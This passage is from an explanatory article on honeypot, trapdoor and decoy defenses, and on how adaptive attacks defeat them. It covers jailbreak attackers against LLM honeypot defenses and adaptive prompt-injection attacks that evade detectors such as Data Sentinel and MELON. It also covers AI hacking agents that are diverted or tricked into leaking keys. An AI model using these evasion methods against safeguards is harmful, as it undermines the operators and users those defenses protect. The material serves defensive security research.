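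A different attacker trains directly on a collection of usable harmful answers. It adjusts two artificial input vectors, placed before the request, to make the target model more likely to produce such answers. This attack requires the model's weights and uses no judge that honeypots could mislead.

The table compares each defense without and with honeypots. "Harmful" is the average rate over four judges, and "usable" is the rate according to the stronger judge.

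| Model and defense | Reinforcement learning: harmful | Reinforcement learning: usable | Training on usable answers: usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, threshold | 79% → 60% | 58% → 32% | 52% → 68% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, circuit breaking | 47% → 55% | 13% → 20% | 51% → 71% |
| Qwen-3-8B, threshold | 74% → 53% | 60% → 39% | 41% → 45% |
| Qwen-3-8B, circuit breaking | 73% → 55% | 44% → 8% | 61% → 32% |

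Against the reinforcement learning attacker, honeypots made usable answers much rarer in three of four cases. The exception was LLaMA with circuit breaking, for which Simko and colleagues had chosen the training settings using other attacks. Human raters also found the Qwen answers less useful with honeypots. With circuit breaking, the average usefulness rating fell from 1.95 to 0.84 out of 4, partly because the model refused more often.

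Honeypots made things worse in three of four cases against the attacker who trained on usable answers. The test covers only 41 requests, so the small change for Qwen with the threshold defense means little, but the increases of 16 and 20 points on LLaMA are harder to dismiss. Simko and colleagues conclude that the defense may need additional training against this kind of tampering.

More plausible bait can work better, but it is also more likely to be usable itself. In another experiment, Simko and colleagues trained the threshold defense with each of four sets of honeypots, ranging from obviously useless to nearly plausible. On LLaMA, with the most obviously useless set, every answer from the reinforcement learning attack that one common judge rated harmful was usable. With the most plausible set, only 47% were. The researchers suggest that obvious nonsense is too far from a real harmful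 answer for the model to end up there when it fails, much as a gradient attack often fails to reach a visible patch. But the stronger judge rated 76% of the most plausible honeypots usable, compared with 15% of the most obviously useless ones. On Qwen, the choice of set made no clear difference.

These two attackers leave out a realistic intermediate case, an attacker who can only send prompts but uses the stronger judge to reward the attack model. That judge is slower and more expensive to run, which is part of the protection Simko and colleagues hope for. But it is an openly available model with 20 billion parameters, so the extra expense would probably not stop a determined attacker.

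## What does the episode show about defenses that predict attacker behavior?

Simko and colleagues trained language models to give honeypot answers. These mostly helped when the attacker relied on a judge that the answers could fool, and mostly made things worse when the attacker used no judge. Trapdoors caught almost all ordinary gradient attacks, but the basic version caught none once Carlini changed the attack's objective. Both defenses rely on a prediction of how the attacker will search, and it is easy to mistake evidence that the prediction is correct for evidence that the defense is secure.

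### What a detection rate can establish

Let B(x) be the set of all pictures within the perturbation budget around x, and let D(x′) be 1 if the detector flags the picture x′. Shan and colleagues ran six attacks and found that, for nearly every picture,

D( A(x) ) = 1 for each tested attack A

Security against an informed attacker requires much more:

D(x′) = 1 for every x′ in B(x) that the classifier wrongly labels t

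With a budget of 8, each pixel value has up to 17 options, so B(x) contains up to 17³⁰⁷² pictures, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. For a given picture and target label, the six attacks tested six of them. The detection rate doesn't estimate the share of adversarial examples the detector would catch, because the attacks all search for a low loss and don't sample B(x) evenly.

An attacker can succeed even if the detector misses few adversarial examples. Suppose it missed only 1% of them, and the attacker could draw adversarial examples at random and check each one against the detector. After 300 draws, the attacker would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of having found an undetected one. A directed search should need fewer attempts.

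A defense could still be secure in practice if undetected examples existed but were too hard to find. Cryptography relies on this kind of difficulty. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes it from a task that takes a few days of GPU computation, which the paper doesn't count as real protection. Carlini's attack on the basic trapdoor took an afternoon, including the time to read the code. To show that undetected examples were too hard to find, the designers would have needed capable people to search thoroughly for them and fail.

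Carlini was reluctant to generalize from his own result. He wrote that we learn little from breaking a defense with plain gradient descent, except that one particular idea doesn't work. The general argument about defenses that predict attacker behavior therefore needs evidence from other defenses.

### Who moves last

Suppose an attacker can reach the target label by two routes, and the detector can watch only one of them. How many attacks it catches depends on who chooses last:

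| What the attacker does | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| always takes the left route, and the defender knows this | 100% |
| sees which route the detector watches, then chooses | 0% |
| knows that the defender chooses at random, but not the outcome | 50% |

Most tests of new defenses resemble the top row. The designers know PGD and the other published attacks, build a trap for them, and measure how many attacks it catches. After deployment, the order is reversed. The model is fixed, and the attacker can study it before choosing an attack. If S(d, a) is the success rate of attack a against defense d, a test with an attack a₀ chosen in advance measures S(d, a₀), but an informed attacker can achieve

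max over a of S(d, a) ≥ S(d, a₀)

An attacker can respond to a trapdoor simply by adding the detector's score to the loss. Randomized signatures move the defender to the bottom row of the table, but only as long as the attacker has no third route that avoids the detector regardless of what the defender chooses.

Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem that for any proposed attack, it is possible to build a non-robust defense that stops it. By 2020 most researchers knew that they had to test against adaptive attacks. The share of defenses with such tests had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time of the study. All thirteen defenses in the study were still less robust than claimed, and the attacks that broke them were simpler than the ones their designers had tried. Some designers had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier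 defense without changing it to suit their own.

Two of the thirteen defenses were detectors that relied on patterns in known attacks. One added random noise to a picture and measured how much the classifier's scores changed. It did well against standard attacks, which usually produce pictures that are unusually sensitive or unusually insensitive to noise. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for adversarial examples whose scores matched those of a normal picture. This reduced the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17%, then to 0% once they also accounted for the noise. The other detector was based on the assumption that no adversarial example could both withstand noise and lie close to another label. Tramèr and colleagues constructed examples with both properties, which reduced accuracy to below 1%, and the detector caught none of them.

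Both detectors failed for the same reason as the trapdoor, though neither used a planted decoy. They detected a side effect of certain search methods, and an attacker could reach the wrong label without producing it. Tramèr and colleagues don't conclude that the underlying ideas are worthless. They found that one of the other defenses made its model somewhat more robust.

### The same pattern in language models

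Five years later, Nasr and colleagues found that language model defenses were being tested less well than image defenses had been a decade earlier. Many designers tested with fixed lists of known malicious prompts or a general-purpose attack given little computing power. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses with attacks adapted to each, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

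One of the 12, Data Sentinel, uses a honeypot prompt against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A detector model first receives the text with an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore everything else. The defense treats a missing key as a sign that the text has hijacked the detector. The designers reported that it missed almost no attacks, including some adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model to find texts that passed this check and still redirected the main model to the attacker's task. The main model then performed that task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

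Tests of another defense, MELON, give a rough idea of how much secrecy helps. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless substitute request and looks for actions that occur in both runs, since those probably come from injected instructions. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense and 95% of the time with full information, so hiding the design stopped some attacks, but far too few to rely on.

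Nasr and colleagues tested different defenses on different tasks, so these results don't rank the defenses. They also gave some of their attacks the detector's confidence score, which a real service might not reveal. The human contestants had less information and still got past every defense they attacked. In the subset of cases that allowed a direct comparison, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

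### When checking a decoy costs something

Honeypots have a longer and better record in network security, where an attacker usually can't examine a decoy without interacting with it. In *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, Rowe, Custy and Duong write that attackers avoid honeypots because they risk exposing their methods there. They suggest making ordinary computers look like honeypots to scare attackers away. An attacker who has a copy of a trapdoored model takes no such risk, because they can check whether an image resembles the trapdoor by running it through the copy once, without the defender knowing.

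Gans (2026), in *Calibrated Bait*, analyzes how the cost of checking affects a defender who plants honeytokens, which are fake passwords or access keys that reveal an intruder who uses them. A small example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a genuine key is worth 3 to the intruder and using a fake one costs 1. If a share q of the keys is fake, using a key without checking it is worth

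3 · (1 − q) − q

on average. This is positive until q reaches 0.75, so a defender who mainly wants to catch intruders would like to plant three fakes for every genuine key.

A perfect check lets the intruder skip the fakes. Its value is the smaller of q and 3 · (1 − q), which is highest at exactly q = 0.75. The mix that suits the defender best therefore also gives the intruder the strongest reason to check. Gans proves that this holds for every informative private test, including imperfect ones. In the example, the defender has to keep the share of fakes low enough that checking doesn't pay:

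| Cost of checking one key | Highest share of fakes among keys the intruder uses unchecked |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0 | 0% |

Suppose the defender has 100 genuine keys and 300 fakes, and the cost of checking falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The defender can now mix only 100 fakes with the genuine keys and has to put the other 200 in a separate group, which the intruder avoids. The intruder still uses all 100 genuine keys without checking any, but sets off 100 alerts instead of 300. Gans likewise concludes from the full model that the mere possibility of checking can help the intruder and harm the defender, and that a drop in alerts doesn't mean fewer genuine resources are under attack. When this cost falls further, the defender may do better to use decoys to discourage attacks instead of catching them.

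Gans writes about access keys, but a white-box classifier with a known signature also fits the bottom row of the table. Even an attacker who lacks the signature can estimate it from ordinary attacks. The warning about alerts applies too, because an owner whose trapdoor detector flags fewer pictures each month can't tell whether attackers have given up or learned to avoid it.

Honeypots that are easy to recognize also deter attackers less. In an example from *Deception by Design* (2015), an attacker who can't recognize honeypots gives up entirely when about half of the systems are honeypots, but one with some ability to recognize them keeps attacking.

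A network honeypot can still be useful when an attacker can recognize it. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) studies an AI agent that breaks into computers on a limited budget and checks whether each one is real after entering it. Without this check, the agent confirmed an average of 2.66 real computers instead of 3.66, and spent about 40% more before it confirmed the first. But it entered honeypots at the same rate, 58%, with or without the check. By the time the agent recognized a honeypot, it had already connected to it, which is enough to alert the defender.

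### Honeypots against hacking agents

Three trials from 2026 test decoys against AI agents that attack software on their own. They differ in how much the defender has to predict about the attacker.

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) placed a decoy next to a web page with a real weakness, which remained within reach. The decoy adapts its answers to the agent's behavior and eventually tries to trick the agent into sending a secret key from its own computer. The researchers tested eight agents, each with two language models and three runs per model. The agents reached their real target in 46 of 48 runs without a defense (95.8%) and in 38 of 48 with the decoy (79.2%). They sent a key in nine runs.

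Two of the eight agents sent all nine keys and accounted for six of the eight attacks that the decoy prevented. In three other agents, the models recognized the request for a key as a trap and refused. Another agent ran its tools in a sandbox with no access to the key, so it couldn't have sent the key. A defender who had tested only the two susceptible agents would have greatly overestimated the decoy's effectiveness.

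The defense in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't depend on the agent preferring the decoy. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's code, plants fake pages and passwords, and marks parts of the application as risky. If a client touches a fake or sends a suspicious request to a risky part, a router sends all its later requests to an isolated copy instead of the real application. The attacking agents were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions.

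| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defense | Real application compromised, with decoys and router |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used in the design | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

Nine of ARTEX's 40 runs with the defense on the original tasks were invalid. For the tasks that ARTEX had solved without a defense, the results are compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.6%. In about half of its runs against decoys, ARTEX's attack worked on the copy while the real application stayed intact, so the defense diverted the attack instead of stopping it. One run per task is too few to tell whether the decoys also made attacks harder.

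This defense predicts only that an attacker will do something suspicious before succeeding. That prediction is more plausible than one about which target the attacker will prefer, but an informed attacker could still exploit it. The router treated each attacker as a single client, and Roh and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who changed identity would start with a clean record. Both agents were told to distrust convenient shortcuts, but not whether a honeypot was present, and neither knew how the router worked.

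Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, give the attacker the program's complete source code. Their system, RedHerring, adds code that looks vulnerable but can never run. Reaching the apparent weakness requires an input x that satisfies an equation such as

x² ≡ A (mod N)

which means that x² and A leave the same remainder when divided by N. The defender multiplies two secret prime numbers to get N and chooses A so that no solution exists. With the primes 3 and 7, for example, N is 21 and A could be 5, because no square leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 21. Anyone can confirm this by trying every remainder from 0 to 20. With very large primes that is impossible, and no efficient method is known for someone who doesn't have the primes.

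This gives the defender a computational advantage that trapdoors don't provide. The defender can prove with little computation that the decoy is safe, while an attacker with the same code can't easily rule it out. The method can be public as long as the primes stay secret, as in cryptography.

Zhang and colleagues inserted five decoys into each of 70 versions of open-source programs and gave agents three hours to find real weaknesses. Across five language models, the agents found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real weaknesses than they did without decoys, and they spent 31% to 52% of their output on the decoys. The researchers then repeated the test on the most affected model, warning it that decoys might be present. The reduction shrank from 60.4% to 37.2%, measured against the same model given the warning but no decoys.

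The defense still has a large effect on an attacker who has been warned about it, but the warning was general. A more specialized attacker could program the agent to skip conditions that look like hard number theory. Zhang and colleagues reply that this would also skip real weaknesses behind similar code, which is probably true of only some programs. The agents still found many real weaknesses and would presumably find more with a larger budget, so RedHerring increases the resources an attack needs but doesn't make the program secure.

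### The case for imperfect traps

Defenders can reasonably object that testing a defense against the best possible attacker reveals little about how it will perform against the attackers they actually face. Chee (2026) reports in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* that research by two security companies showed AI models often fall for decoys. Roh and colleagues saw agents ignore their own suspicions. In five runs, ARTEX called one planted item a decoy and reported another as genuine. Nasr and colleagues also grant that detectors are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

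If a share a of attacks is adaptive, and a detector catches 97% of the others but no adaptive ones, its overall detection rate is

0.97 · (1 − a)

If 10% of attacks are adaptive, the figure is still 87%. To rely on it, a defender needs records of real attacks, weighted by the harm they could do, because the most capable attackers may also be the most dangerous. The share of adaptive attacks can also change quickly. According to Roh and colleagues, ARTEX came out in July 2026, and attackers were using it in real intrusions by late August. Once someone publishes a program that evades a defense, other attackers can run it without understanding how it works.

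A defender can plan for this uncertainty. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) models attackers who usually choose good targets but not always the best one. In the standard version of such a model, the probability of choosing target j is proportional to

exp( λ · U(j) )

where U(j) is the target's value to the attacker and λ measures how consistently the attacker picks the better option. With two targets worth 1 and 0, the attacker picks the better one 50% of the time at λ = 0, 73% at λ = 1 and 99% at λ = 5. The defender doesn't know λ, so the paper starts from a range of plausible values and chooses how to distribute the decoys accordingly. The attacker may know the odds but not where each decoy is. This is safer than planning for one predicted behavior, but it assumes that attackers can't easily tell decoys from real targets.

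Keeping the detector secret can help too, especially if the defender can replace it after a leak. To support this claim, the defender needs to test the detector against an attacker who knows everything about the method except the secret and may send as many queries as a real user could. The defender also needs to show that a replacement stops attacks prepared against the old version. Randomized signatures came close to this protection, but about 40% of attacks still succeeded in the designers' tests. *Rouxii* (2026) finds that AI agents built to expect deception detect and sabotage more honeypots than ordinary agents do, so secrecy about individual decoys may become less valuable as agents improve.

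Making attackers use more resources is valuable even when every attack eventually succeeds, but few studies measure this effect well. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) notes that most models represent the resources involved in deception as an abstract number, and proposes comparing what the attacker uses to explore a decoy with what the defender uses to maintain it. RedHerring's evaluation provides some of the defender's figures. Inserting the decoys took about 69 minutes per program, made the source code 13.8% longer and slowed the program by less than 1%. For trapdoors, most of the attacker's work was in designing the attack, which nobody has to repeat now that the method is public.

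### Better tests before publication

Shan and colleagues gave Carlini their code before publication, so their paper could warn readers that the basic defense was broken. If the outside test had happened before submission instead of after acceptance, both sides would have had time to find out whether the repairs worked.

Tramèr and colleagues were similarly open, contacting the designers of all thirteen defenses before publishing and offering to share adversarial examples or code. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results. Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers spend time trying to break their own defense by hand, publish the code, and make it easy for others to attack the defense. Automated tools are not a substitute for attacks by hand. Of the four defenses that both AutoAttack and Tramèr and colleagues tested, AutoAttack only partly broke two that the researchers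 broke completely.

Designers can also check whether an attack is strong enough to test a defense. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of one evaluation because the attack often failed even with no limit on how much it could change the input. The trapdoor designers could have run the same check by removing the penalty on large changes from their own joint-loss attack. With no limit, an attacker could replace a stop sign with a photograph of a real speed-limit sign, and a detector with a 5% false positive rate would accept about 95% of such photographs. If the detector had still caught most of the attack's results, the attack would have been too weak to test the defense.

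Reporting a separate detection rate for each attack can also hide weaknesses. If two attacks each evade the detector on 30% of pictures, an attacker who tries both succeeds on between 30% and 60%, depending on how much the two sets of pictures overlap. Counting a picture as protected only if every attack on it fails gives a better estimate of what an informed attacker could do.

Even a well-documented break may not reach later readers. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) describes the trapdoor defense as accurately detecting state-of-the-art attacks and mentions its robustness to adaptive ones. Its entry on the trapdoor omits both Carlini's attack and the stronger one from 2021, as well as the designers' acknowledgment that the basic version fails. Its entry on defensive distillation, an older method, likewise repeats the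 original success figures, although Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2016 that the defense was not robust. Someone choosing a defense from this survey would not learn that attackers had beaten the basic trapdoor nearly five years earlier.
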